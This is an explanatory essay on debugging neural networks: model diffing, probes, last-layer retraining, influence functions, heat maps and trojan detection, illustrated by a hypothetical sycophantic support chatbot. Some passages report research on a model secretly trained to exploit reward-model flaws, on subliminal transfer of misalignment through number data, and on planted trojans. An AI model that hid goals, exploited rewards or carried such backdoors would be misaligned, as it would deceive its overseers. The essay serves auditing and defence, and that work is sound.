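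Looking inside both models is unnecessary if comparing their outputs reveals the same differences. In the ADL experiment, an agent learned much less from asking each model 50 questions than from a few averaged activations, but when asking questions it saw only the models' written replies. Logits contain more information than replies because they also show small changes in the probability of words the model never chose. *Diff Mining* compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its base and finds words characteristic of the training, even on unrelated text. At least some of what ADL reads from activations can therefore also be found in the outputs, if the logits of both models are available.

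Other work from 2026 uses only text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared SAE-based diffing with having a language model describe how two models' outputs differ, and found the simpler approach competitive. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* presents an agent that looks for differences in behaviour and then tests whether they are real. These results concern what a model does differently, and they are a good reason to start with outputs when nobody knows which behaviours an update has changed. A sentence such as "the new model agrees with customers more often" is easier to act on than a list of latents.

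Any comparison with a base model can also reveal changes other than the unusual behaviours that auditors want to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that such comparisons fail to isolate these behaviours, and proposes two ways to make them stand out. The first keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, where the effect of fine-tuning seems to be concentrated. The second needs only the logits and generates text that exaggerates the difference between the two models.

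The retailer's engineers already know which behaviour changed, so they need to find the cause. If they saved the model's weights after reinforcement learning but before fine-tuning on transcripts, they should test that version on the 400 false claims before training any crosscoder. If it already agrees with about half of them, the customers' ratings are the likely cause. If it agrees with only about 5%, as the old model did, the problem appeared during the fine-tuning on transcripts, though the earlier training may have made the model more susceptible. Diffing the versions immediately before and after that stage would then leave fewer irrelevant changes to examine than diffing the whole update.

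## Telling faults in the data from faults in the representation

The retailer's engineers could use a saved copy of the model to find out which stage of training introduced the agreement, but not what that stage did to the model. If the model no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones, it has to learn to do so again, but a small adjustment near the output might be enough if it has only stopped acting on the distinction.

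Let $c(x)$ be the distinction that the right output depends on. For a message $x$ about returns, $c(x)$ is whether the customer's claim contradicts the policy.

| Fault | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Data fault | Some change to the training data, with the training procedure left alone, would produce a model without the bug |
| Representation fault | On inputs where the model fails, no simple classifier can recover $c(x)$ from its activations at any layer |
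| Readout fault | On those inputs a simple classifier can recover $c(x)$, but the output doesn't vary with $c(x)$ as it should |

"Simple" usually means linear. The definitions need this restriction because, without it, almost nothing would count as a representation fault. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything in the input.

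A data fault can cause either of the other two. Training on transcripts without disputes might cause a model to lose the distinction between true and false claims, or to keep it but with less effect on its replies. The original cause can also lie outside the data. A vision model that shrinks every picture before processing it can't read small print, however many receipts it trains on. It is more useful to ask which change would repair the behaviour than to argue over whether a bug is "really" in the data or in the representation.

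Beekman adapts a distinction from earlier work between what a model should know, which is what the task requires, and what it really knows, which is what it demonstrably relies on when an investigator varies its inputs. The investigator compares the two to ask whether the model lacks the capability, has it but fails to apply it, or relies on an unintended cue. A missing capability suggests a representation fault, an unapplied one suggests a readout fault, and an unintended cue often points to the data. In Beekman's example, a model leaves important names out of its summaries. It should use the whole document, but attribution shows that it relies mostly on the opening sentences. An investigator can then check whether the same thing happens with other documents.

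### Three tests in order of cost

The engineers can start with a probe, which takes minutes to train. They collect true and false claims, balanced so that nothing else in the messages predicts whether a claim is true, and fit a linear classifier at every layer.

Next, they freeze every layer except the last, the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, and retrain that layer on balanced examples. In a chat model this matrix affects every word, so they would adjust only the choice between "Yes" and "No" at the start of a reply. This amounts to fitting a probe on the final activation and using it to determine the output. It can fail even when a probe on an earlier layer succeeds, because information that is readable at layer 12 may be gone by layer 32.

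The last and most expensive test is to restore the missing disputes to the transcripts and repeat the fine-tuning from the same starting weights. The engineers should also repeat the fine-tuning once with the uncorrected transcripts, because two training runs can differ by chance.

The invented results below show how the tests work together. The deployed model agrees with 62% of false claims. The altered models all still confirm at least 95% of true claims, so none of the repairs works by making the model reject every claim.

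| Case | Best probe accuracy | Agreement after retraining the final layer | Agreement after correcting the transcripts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 7% | 6% | Readout fault caused by the transcripts |
| B | 96% | 7% | 60% | Readout fault with another cause, such as the ratings |
| C | 95% | 56% | 8% | Readout fault that starts before the final layer, caused by the transcripts |
| D | 54% | 59% | 7% | Representation fault caused by the transcripts |
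| E | 54% | 59% | 58% | Representation fault with another cause |

In case A, the engineers can ship a new final layer today, but they should still correct the transcripts, or the bug will return with the next round of training. In case B, correcting the transcripts first would have wasted a training run. In case C, they also need to retrain some of the later layers. In case D, no adjustment near the output will help, because the necessary information is missing there. In case E, they need to re-examine the reward, the size of the model or the way it receives its input.

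Real models with the same symptom can also give different probe results. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested seven models on sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. A small Qwen model averaged 59% accuracy and Gemma-4 E4B 56%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a linear probe identified the right person 94% of the time in the Qwen model and only 60% of the time in Gemma. The Qwen model seems to have a readout fault. Gemma may have a representation fault, unless it encodes the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read.

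A larger model didn't solve the problem. On one version of the task, Qwen3-14B answered 96% of the "told" sentences correctly but only 58% of the "promised" ones, where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. A probe scored 100% on both. These figures come from only 48 test items, and Lu and colleagues report the best probe over all layers and several combinations of words, so the probe scores are optimistic, as they acknowledge.

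### Waterbirds and the final layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the final-layer test as a repair. Its main example was Waterbirds, a set of photographs made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are over water and 95% of landbirds are over land, so the background is a spurious cue. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 images.

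Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network trained on these pictures had learned anything about birds by replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained on data with no exceptions to the background rule, scored 38.4% in the worst group on ordinary test pictures and 94% on those with grey backgrounds. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird in their predictions.

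The researchers then discarded the final layer of a trained network and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported every group:

| Group | Original network | New final layer |
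|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy rose where bird and background conflict and fell slightly where they agree, as expected from a classifier that relies less on the background. But the repair can look like a mistake on a routine test. When Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by how common the group was in training, the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

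The new final layer also did about as well as Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds and two other benchmarks, the two methods' worst-group accuracies differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, Group DRO was 3 points better. So on most of these benchmarks, the data had damaged the final layer but left the representation fairly good.

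That may be partly due to earlier training, because the Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The label depended on the harder picture, but in some training sets the digit also predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on those sets got every image in the worst group wrong. When the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a classifier could still recover it from the network's features. When it was a car or a truck, a classifier could recover it reliably only if the digit didn't match the label in some of the training images, though as few as 1% was enough. In these experiments, a fault in the data became a fault in the representation only when the cue predicted the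 label perfectly and was much simpler than the real task.

Why the final layer favours the background is partly a matter of scale. Suppose that a bird feature takes the values $\pm 1$ and a background feature $\pm 5$. To contribute a score of 1, the bird feature needs a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of only 1/5. Training commonly penalises the squared weight, so a feature of size $s$ costs

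$$w^2 = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

which is 1 for the bird and 0.04 for the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general result, in which a classifier favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally. It requires no knowledge of the spurious cue. The same preference affects probes, so a probe trained on unbalanced messages may read a spurious cue instead of the distinction the engineers care about.

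In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining the final layer helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones. They first suspected that examples the network had never seen were helping the new layer find a fairer boundary, but their measurements didn't support this. When they controlled the balance of the groups, the new layer generally beat ordinary training only if its examples were better balanced than the original data. The engineers can therefore retrain a final layer on unbalanced messages as a control. If it repairs the model as well as a layer retrained on balanced messages, something other than the balance of the data is responsible.

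The final-layer test can also partly succeed in a way that is easy to misread. Le and colleagues applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. With a new final layer, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94% to 78%. Some units in the network responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when both were present. New final weights can't separate cues merged in one unit, although other units might respond to the lesion alone. The evidence for the mixed units comes from heat maps of a few examples, and Le and colleagues admit that the maps may be inaccurate. Even so, the fall in accuracy on benign lesions suggests that reweighting alone doesn't repair this network.

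### What a successful probe proves

A probe's success is not enough to show that a model represents and uses a piece of information. The probe may have learned the task by itself, or it may have found information that the model never uses.

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes again. Since random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

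$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real labels, but the small neural network could have scored well on almost any labels. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer was more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer may score higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

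Low selectivity can also come from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So accuracy on random labels depends partly on how well the activations preserve each word's identity, not only on the probe's power.

The retailer's engineers could assign a random "true" or "false" to each combination of product and time limit, such as "headphones, 60 days", and keep that label wherever the combination appears. If their probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may be memorising combinations. Testing it on products left out of its training data would help show whether it is.

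Some published results look much weaker when compared with a probe trained on random labels. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looked for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer although the right one is readable inside it. A trained probe found the right answer in 27% to 31% of failures, but a probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%. Roughly a third to a half of the apparent readout faults could therefore come from the probe and its training procedure. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a much stronger signal. On trials where the model had chosen the wrong value, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, though a probe trained only on mistakes might learn to reverse a habitual mistake.

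Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that either did or didn't require a given grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested use directly by removing properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measuring how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much removing that property changed the predictions.

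Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, repeated this kind of test with sparse autoencoder latents. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with an existing truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two latents were in the top 16 on both measures. Ablating latents that ranked high on both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating latents that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and ablating random latents changed 1%. When they chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for latents high on both measures and 8.5% for those high only on alignment.

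Ablating the shared latents in that experiment changed some of the model's answers but didn't make them more honest. It mostly pushed the model towards saying "False". In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy didn't improve.

By Beekman's standard, a probe alone can never establish what a model knows, because it doesn't show what the model relies on. The same doubt applies to the probes that detected a hint's influence when written descriptions of the activations did not. A good probe result gives the engineers a reason to try the final-layer test, or to edit the representation and see whether the reply changes. If neither changes the output, the probe may have found something that doesn't contribute to the bug.

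### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with one conversation in which the model had replied in Russian. They used a natural language autoencoder to describe its activations as it read the user's message. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian.

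The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne", so the mention of vodka, though an obvious possible trigger, was not a necessary cause. "Russian" had also appeared in the descriptions before the model reached that word. The edit doesn't show which other feature of the message the model was responding to.

The researchers then examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it wrote anything in that language. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, which makes it unlikely that the verbalizer just tended to invent foreign languages.

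A model that settles on a user's "real" language without any plausible evidence has probably learned to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward the model for inferring a prompt's original language from faint traces of translation. They later found training data of this kind.

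The fault here was in the data more than in the representation. The mismatched pairs had taught the model to encode a guess about the user's native language and base its reply on that guess. A new final layer might have suppressed the Russian words, but the model would still have kept guessing people's native languages. Fixing the problem requires correcting or removing the pairs.

The published account doesn't report retraining the model on corrected data, which would be the most direct test of the cause, or say how many mismatched pairs there were. The explanation is still persuasive, because the researchers predicted an unusual defect in the data and then found it. Language-identification software could have found the same pairs by searching for English prompts with replies in other languages, but only if someone had thought to check for them.

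### Searching the training data for a cause

Without a hypothesis as specific as mismatched translations, investigators need a way to rank training examples by their likely effect. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. Koh and Liang (2017) applied this old statistical method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a training example $z$ and an output under investigation $q$, the score is

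$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$, which determines the direction in which training on $z$ moves the weights, and $\nabla L(q)$ is the gradient of the loss on the output $q$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive score means that counting $z$ more heavily in training would make the output more likely.

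In a hypothetical model with two weights, let $\nabla L(q) = (2, 1)$ and let $H$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Two training examples have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their dot products with $\nabla L(q)$ are 4 and 1, so the first example seems four times as important. With $H^{-1}$ included, both score 1, because the rest of the data constrain the first weight four times as strongly and the same gradient moves it only a quarter as far.

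A real model's $H$ is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. In small models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the output, while in larger ones they were more likely to share its theme. A passage's influence fell to almost nothing when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

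An influence score estimates the effect of a small change near the finished weights, which may differ from the effect of training without the example. Investigators should therefore remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of retraining after removing the same number of examples at random.

Ranking single examples can also hide a cause that is spread over many of them. Suppose that one strange transcript scores 3, while 10,000 routine transcripts, in which an agent confirms a limit that the customer has stated, score 0.002 each. The strange transcript tops the list, but together the routine ones contribute 20. An investigator can instead add up the scores by feature, using the latents of a sparse autoencoder to group the examples:

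$$G_i = \sum_{z\,:\,\text{latent } i \text{ is active on } z} I(z, q)$$

A large total may indicate a kind of example to examine. But the grouping is only as good as the latents, and an example that activates several latents counts towards several totals.

Projecting examples onto a persona vector, the direction $v$ for a trait, takes much less computation, because it requires no gradients. For each training prompt $x$, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, compared the reply $y$ in the training data with the reply $y'$ that the model would have written anyway:

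$$\Delta P = \big(h(x, y) - h(x, y')\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a reply. If the training reply projects to 3.0 and the model's own reply to 0.5, the difference is 2.5, and training on that example should push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because some prompts produce high values whatever the reply.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three traits: malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The average difference over a dataset predicted how strongly a model would show the trait after training on that dataset. In real chat data, training on examples with a high difference strengthened the trait more than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the examples with a high difference for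 sycophancy were requests for romantic role-play, which a person checking the data for flattery might well have missed.

Such rankings fail on the retailer's transcripts. In nearly every transcript the customer is right, the agent agrees, and the old model would have agreed too, so the projection difference would be close to zero everywhere. Influence functions can help a little when the fault is missing examples, because the formula also works for examples that were never in the data. The engineers could write a conversation in which an agent corrects a customer and estimate whether adding it would make the bad reply less likely.

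Investigators can also search the wrong data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Some of its pretraining documents described those flaws. Auditors that could search only the pretraining data did better than auditors that could search everything. Those with full access seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and spent most of their time there.

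### Subliminal learning

All these searches look for examples with a recognisable connection to the bug. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results to leave only numbers in a fixed format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. Before fine-tuning, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

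The same thing happened with a harmful trait. When the numbers came from a model with emergent misalignment, the copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data.

The effect largely depended on both models sharing the same starting weights, and a short derivation shows why. Let the model that writes the data, the teacher, differ from the starting weights by a small change $\delta_T$, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta_T$. A fresh copy, the student, takes one small training step towards those outputs,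 minimising the squared difference. With a learning rate of $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change included a love of owls, a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move towards the teacher's weights. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The derivation covers one small step, but the experiments used many, so it explains why the effect is possible but not how large it should be.

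Subliminal learning is a data fault by the definition at the start of this section, because replacing the numbers with ones from an ordinary model removes the trait. But no single example is wrong, so an investigator could read the entire dataset without finding anything to correct. The trained model can be easier to examine than the data, as the average activation differences from the cat-loving model showed.

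Developers can also record which model wrote each part of their training data. If the retailer had used a flattering version of its own model to tidy the support transcripts, the engineers could have an ordinary version tidy the same transcripts, repeat the fine-tuning, and compare how often the two fine-tuned models agree with the 400 false claims.

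## Spurious cues in vision models

The researchers who used Waterbirds knew the backgrounds were misleading, because the dataset's creators had pasted them in. The developers of a deployed vision model usually don't know what else in their images correlates with the correct label. Suppose the retailer has a second model that classifies photographs of returned headphones as damaged or undamaged. One warehouse handles most of the damaged returns, and its staff photograph everything on a blue mat. A model trained on these photographs might learn to classify anything on a blue mat as damaged.

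The mat would be a spurious cue, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for how far a model $f$ relies on such a cue. The investigator takes pictures $x$ without the cue, keeps those that the model does not assign to the cue's class $j$, and adds the cue to them:

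$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The engineers might edit the mat into 200 photographs that the model classifies as undamaged. If the model then classifies 174 of the 200 as damaged, the score is 0.87. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as reliant on a cue if its score is above 0.85, and as not reliant on it if the score is below 0.1.

Like a spurious cue, a legitimate context cue comes from an object's surroundings, but it has a real connection to the answer. A crushed box is evidence of damaged headphones at any warehouse. No statistic separates the two kinds of cue, so someone who knows the subject has to decide. A model can also rely too heavily on legitimate context. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised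 boats mainly by the water under them and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

A labelling error is an incorrect label in the training data, such as an intact pair of headphones marked as damaged. Checking examples one at a time can reveal it. A spurious cue may be present even when every label is correct, and it appears only as a pattern across many examples. Consistent labelling errors can also create a spurious cue. If staff mark everything with a price sticker as damaged, the model will learn to look for stickers.

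### The horse tag and the hip fractures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image regions. They seemed about equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

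The older classifier relied mainly on a photographer's tag near the bottom left of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network, probably because it had already learned about horse-like animals from the larger ImageNet collection.

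*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the tag for many years. The test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures, so relying on them improved the test score. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

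Adebayo and colleagues cite a case in which a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner used for the X-ray. A hospital might use one scanner mostly for patients with suspected fractures. The scanner type would then correlate with the diagnosis without being evidence of a broken bone, and the model could fail at a hospital that used its scanners differently.

### What a heat map shows

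Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with heat maps, which colour each pixel by its importance for an output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output score $f(x)$. At each layer it divides the score among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Other heat maps show the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output. These can disagree with relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output, because a pixel can have a steep gradient without contributing much. In a model that played the video game Breakout, relevance maps highlighted the ball, while gradient maps highlighted the area around it, where a ball would have changed the model's predictions most.

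Even an accurate heat map shows only where the important pixels are, not what the model detects there. If a map highlights the headphones, the model might be responding to a crack, the colour of the plastic, or the lighting in one warehouse. If it highlights the mat, the model might be detecting blue, a woven texture, or the contrast between the mat and the headphones. Some cues, such as a slight blur or a reddish tint, have no location because they affect the whole picture.

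### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would alert a developer to a cue that nobody had mentioned. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class. They also trained models without these cues. For the tag, they compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for simple gradient maps of tagged pictures:

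| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it. On the dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more when the model ignored it. An investigator who saw a bright tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was using it. None of the four heat-map methods tested reliably revealed the blur.

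A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at pictures without one, where the maps have no tag to highlight. On untagged hand X-rays, gradient maps from the two kinds of model did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37. But the developer would have no clean model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag caused it.

The study also tested TCAV, a method that checks whether a named concept affects a class. The investigator trains a linear probe to tell pictures that show the concept from pictures that don't, and uses the probe's direction $v$ to represent the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which a small step along $v$ raises the score $F_k$ for class $k$:

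$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla_h F_k(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures in the class and $h(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$. If a step towards "blue mat" raises the "damaged" score for 90 of 100 pictures of damaged headphones, the TCAV score is 0.9. The method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. It also requires the developer to name the concept. Scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal that a model was relying on a tag.

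In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible cues. With TCAV, it was 3 without a warning and 2 with one. Explanations therefore made people more cautious, but only those with both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty models.

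*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation. However, people may not be able to recognise a cue even when an explanation contains information about it.

### Finding trojans

Stephen Casper's MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), scores diagnostic tools by whether they help people find trojans. A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a model so that a trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong answer. In the full experiment, reported in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues put 12 trojans into an ImageNet classifier. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were changes to the style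 of the whole image, and four were real objects. For one of these objects, a fork, the researchers relabelled training pictures that contained it as "cicada".

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures containing a pasted trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most methods performed little or no better than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the model.

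They then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which search for images that push the model towards a chosen answer. Most generate these images from scratch, so the investigator needs no examples of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method raised average accuracy above 50%, and none worked for the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin. Images based on single neurons helped less than images based directly on the target answer.

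Real debugging is probably harder, because nobody provides a list of eight possible causes, and trojans tend to create unusually strong associations. But the results come from only 12 trojans and one form of question, so Casper and colleagues caution that a tool's failure is not strong evidence that it has no value.

### Clustering heat maps and labelling neurons

People are poor at spotting an unfamiliar cue when they look at one picture at a time, so some methods search a whole dataset or model and summarise what they find. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps for all the horse pictures by similarity and found that the older classifier relied on four kinds of cue: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures.

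Clustering also showed that the neural network had learned to use padding as a cue for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue. They had missed the cue when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's outputs.

More recent work labels the model's components instead. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collects the pictures that most activate each neuron and crops them to the relevant part. A CLIP-type model $\mathcal{F}$ then turns each crop into an embedding, and the average represents the neuron:

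$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$, usually about 30. CLIP places pictures and words in the same space, so an investigator can type "palm tree" and find the neurons whose averages lie closest to it. The software also measures how much each neuron contributes to each answer. Neurons that matter but match none of the expected concepts go on a list for a person to examine. This is an advantage over TCAV, because nobody has to guess the cue beforehand.

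In a widely used ImageNet classifier, the neurons that contributed to predicting "ox" included some for palm trees, carts, Indian people and watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 other classes and found that the classifier used spurious or background features for all of them, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

A neuron can contribute to a model's scores without changing many of its answers, so the researchers generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox. Each cue alone seemed almost harmless. The model's "ox" scores for these pictures were easy to tell from its scores for real oxen, with an AUROC (the chance that a random ox picture scores higher than a random picture without an ox) above 0.98. When the pictures combined cues, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five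 answers more than half the time.

They also used SemanticLens on a model that classified skin lesions as melanoma or not. Neurons for red skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and neurons for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. Separately, they retrained the model after removing pictures with these cues and adding artificial cues to other pictures at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures. But when they added a red tint, the model with fewer neurons still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on harmless lesions. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of the cues. Neurons without a suspicious label may have carried the same information, much as some units in the skin-lesion network that Le and colleagues studied responded to both lesions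 and patches.

These studies show that labelling components can reveal cues that nobody had named in advance. However, they looked for naturally occurring cues, while Casper's benchmark used planted ones, so their results don't show whether SemanticLens would get people past 50% on that benchmark.

### Sparse autoencoders and written words in CLIP

Most of SemanticLens's published results concern neurons, although the method also works with SAE latents. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the last layer of several versions of CLIP. For each picture and caption, they used attribution to estimate how much each latent contributed to the match. They then compared a latent's contribution $R_j$ with its usual mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

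$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A $z$ value above 3 marks a latent for inspection. If a latent usually contributes 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but contributes 0.06 to one match, $z = 4$.

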